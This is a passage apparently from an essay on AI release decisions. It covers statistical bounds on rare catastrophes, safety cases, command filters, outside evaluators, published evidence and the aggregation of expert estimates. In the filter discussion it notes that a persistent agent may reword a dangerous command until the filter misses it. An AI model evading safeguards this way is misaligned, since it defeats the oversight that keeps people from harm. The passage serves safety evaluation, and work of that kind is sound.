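The stage almost always catches a system with a rate of 0.001, and the system causes about one catastrophe instead of a thousand. It is much worse at separating a rate of 0.0001 from 0.0002. A system with the lower rate, which is worth releasing, would fail the stage 63% of the time, and one with the higher rate, which should stay unreleased, would pass 14% of the time. The method also works only if the organisation can survive the harm once and will notice when it happens. It would not work for a leaked pathogen design, because stopping after the first leak would be too late.

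Stopping a model quickly helps with failures that develop gradually. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a system that can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. Amodei has proposed requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model that could speed up AI research helps improve later models, and Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. A waiting period provides evidence only if people use it for testing.

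### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

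A safety case can combine pieces of evidence that are each too weak to support a release alone. Suppose the developer in the worked example adds a filter that blocks commands to wipe records. A catastrophe then requires the agent to issue the command and the filter to miss it. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each part. The 500 clean runs then give an upper bound of 0.74% on how often the agent issues the command. To bring the combined rate down to 0.00015, the filter must miss no more than 2% of these commands.

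The developer can test the filter by issuing the dangerous commands itself, without waiting for the agent to misbehave. If the filter blocks all of the first 179, the bound on its miss rate is low enough. This approach takes 500 + 179 tests, compared with about 20,000 clean runs for the agent alone.

This saving assumes that the agent behaves in real use as it did in the tests, and that real dangerous commands are no harder to catch than the planted ones. A good safety case would state and defend both assumptions. The second could easily be false, because an agent that keeps trying to finish its task may reword a command until it gets through. OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails the others may still prevent harm, but they help much less if the same cause can defeat all of them.

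OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) on a leading model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable. By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of its new processes.

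Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, although its operators had a safety case for it. The safety case was supposed to look for hazards that the Nimrod's long clean record had not revealed. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

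### Outside evaluators and published evidence

An outside evaluator has less reason to assume that a system is safe than its developer does. Amodei proposes legislation that would require tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, give evaluators the same access as employees, and let regulators block a release. An evaluator may also accept a developer's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. Zvi notes that METR, an independent group that tests AI models, questioned the method behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

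In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to concentrate on checking developers' claims. Ajeya Cotra, who works on such checks at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. In her view, the field most needs much more concrete evidence, published in enough detail for readers to reach their own conclusions.

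Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents because sharing details privately with competitors is difficult. Independent scientists, who gain less than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient one.

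She accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and companies have trade secrets. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out the prompts it used. Publication can also spoil a test if the questions end up in a later model's training data, or help attackers if it describes a weakness nobody has fixed. These are reasons to withhold particular prompts, but not to withhold how many runs there were, how many failed and how the testers chose them.

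Common standards would make published results easier to compare. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's proposal for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Uncertainty about rivals encourages developers to race, and publishing the evidence could also reduce that uncertainty.

### Expert judgement where the numbers are weak

There may be no useful data for some of the questions in a release decision. Experts still have to judge how bad a catastrophe would be, whether the tests resemble real use, and whether a safeguard would hold if a model persistently tried to get around it. A precise figure can hide how little anyone knows about these things, which is a good reason for OpenAI to consider all the evidence instead of basing the decision on one test score.

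Both Challenger risk estimates were judgements, although the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 looked like a measurement. Their figure was far too low, while the engineers' 1 in 100 was close to the shuttle's eventual record. The engineers had worked with the hardware, and their figure agreed with the record of earlier rockets.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that experts' intuitions are trustworthy only if their field has regular patterns and they have had the chance to learn them from feedback. Nobody has had that kind of feedback about AI catastrophes. Experts may get it for milder failures, so an organisation can ask them to predict how many of those a test will find and then compare their predictions with the results. Roger Cooke's method for combining expert opinions also tests experts on questions with known answers, and gives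 more weight to those who do well.

How an organisation combines expert estimates can decide whether it releases a system. Suppose one expert puts the failure rate in the worked example at 0.00001 and another, equally credible, puts it at 0.001. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.0001, which is below the break-even rate. But the expected loss depends on the ordinary average, which is about 0.0005, more than three times the break-even rate. An organisation that used the logarithmic midpoint would therefore release the system even though its expected loss is too high to justify release.
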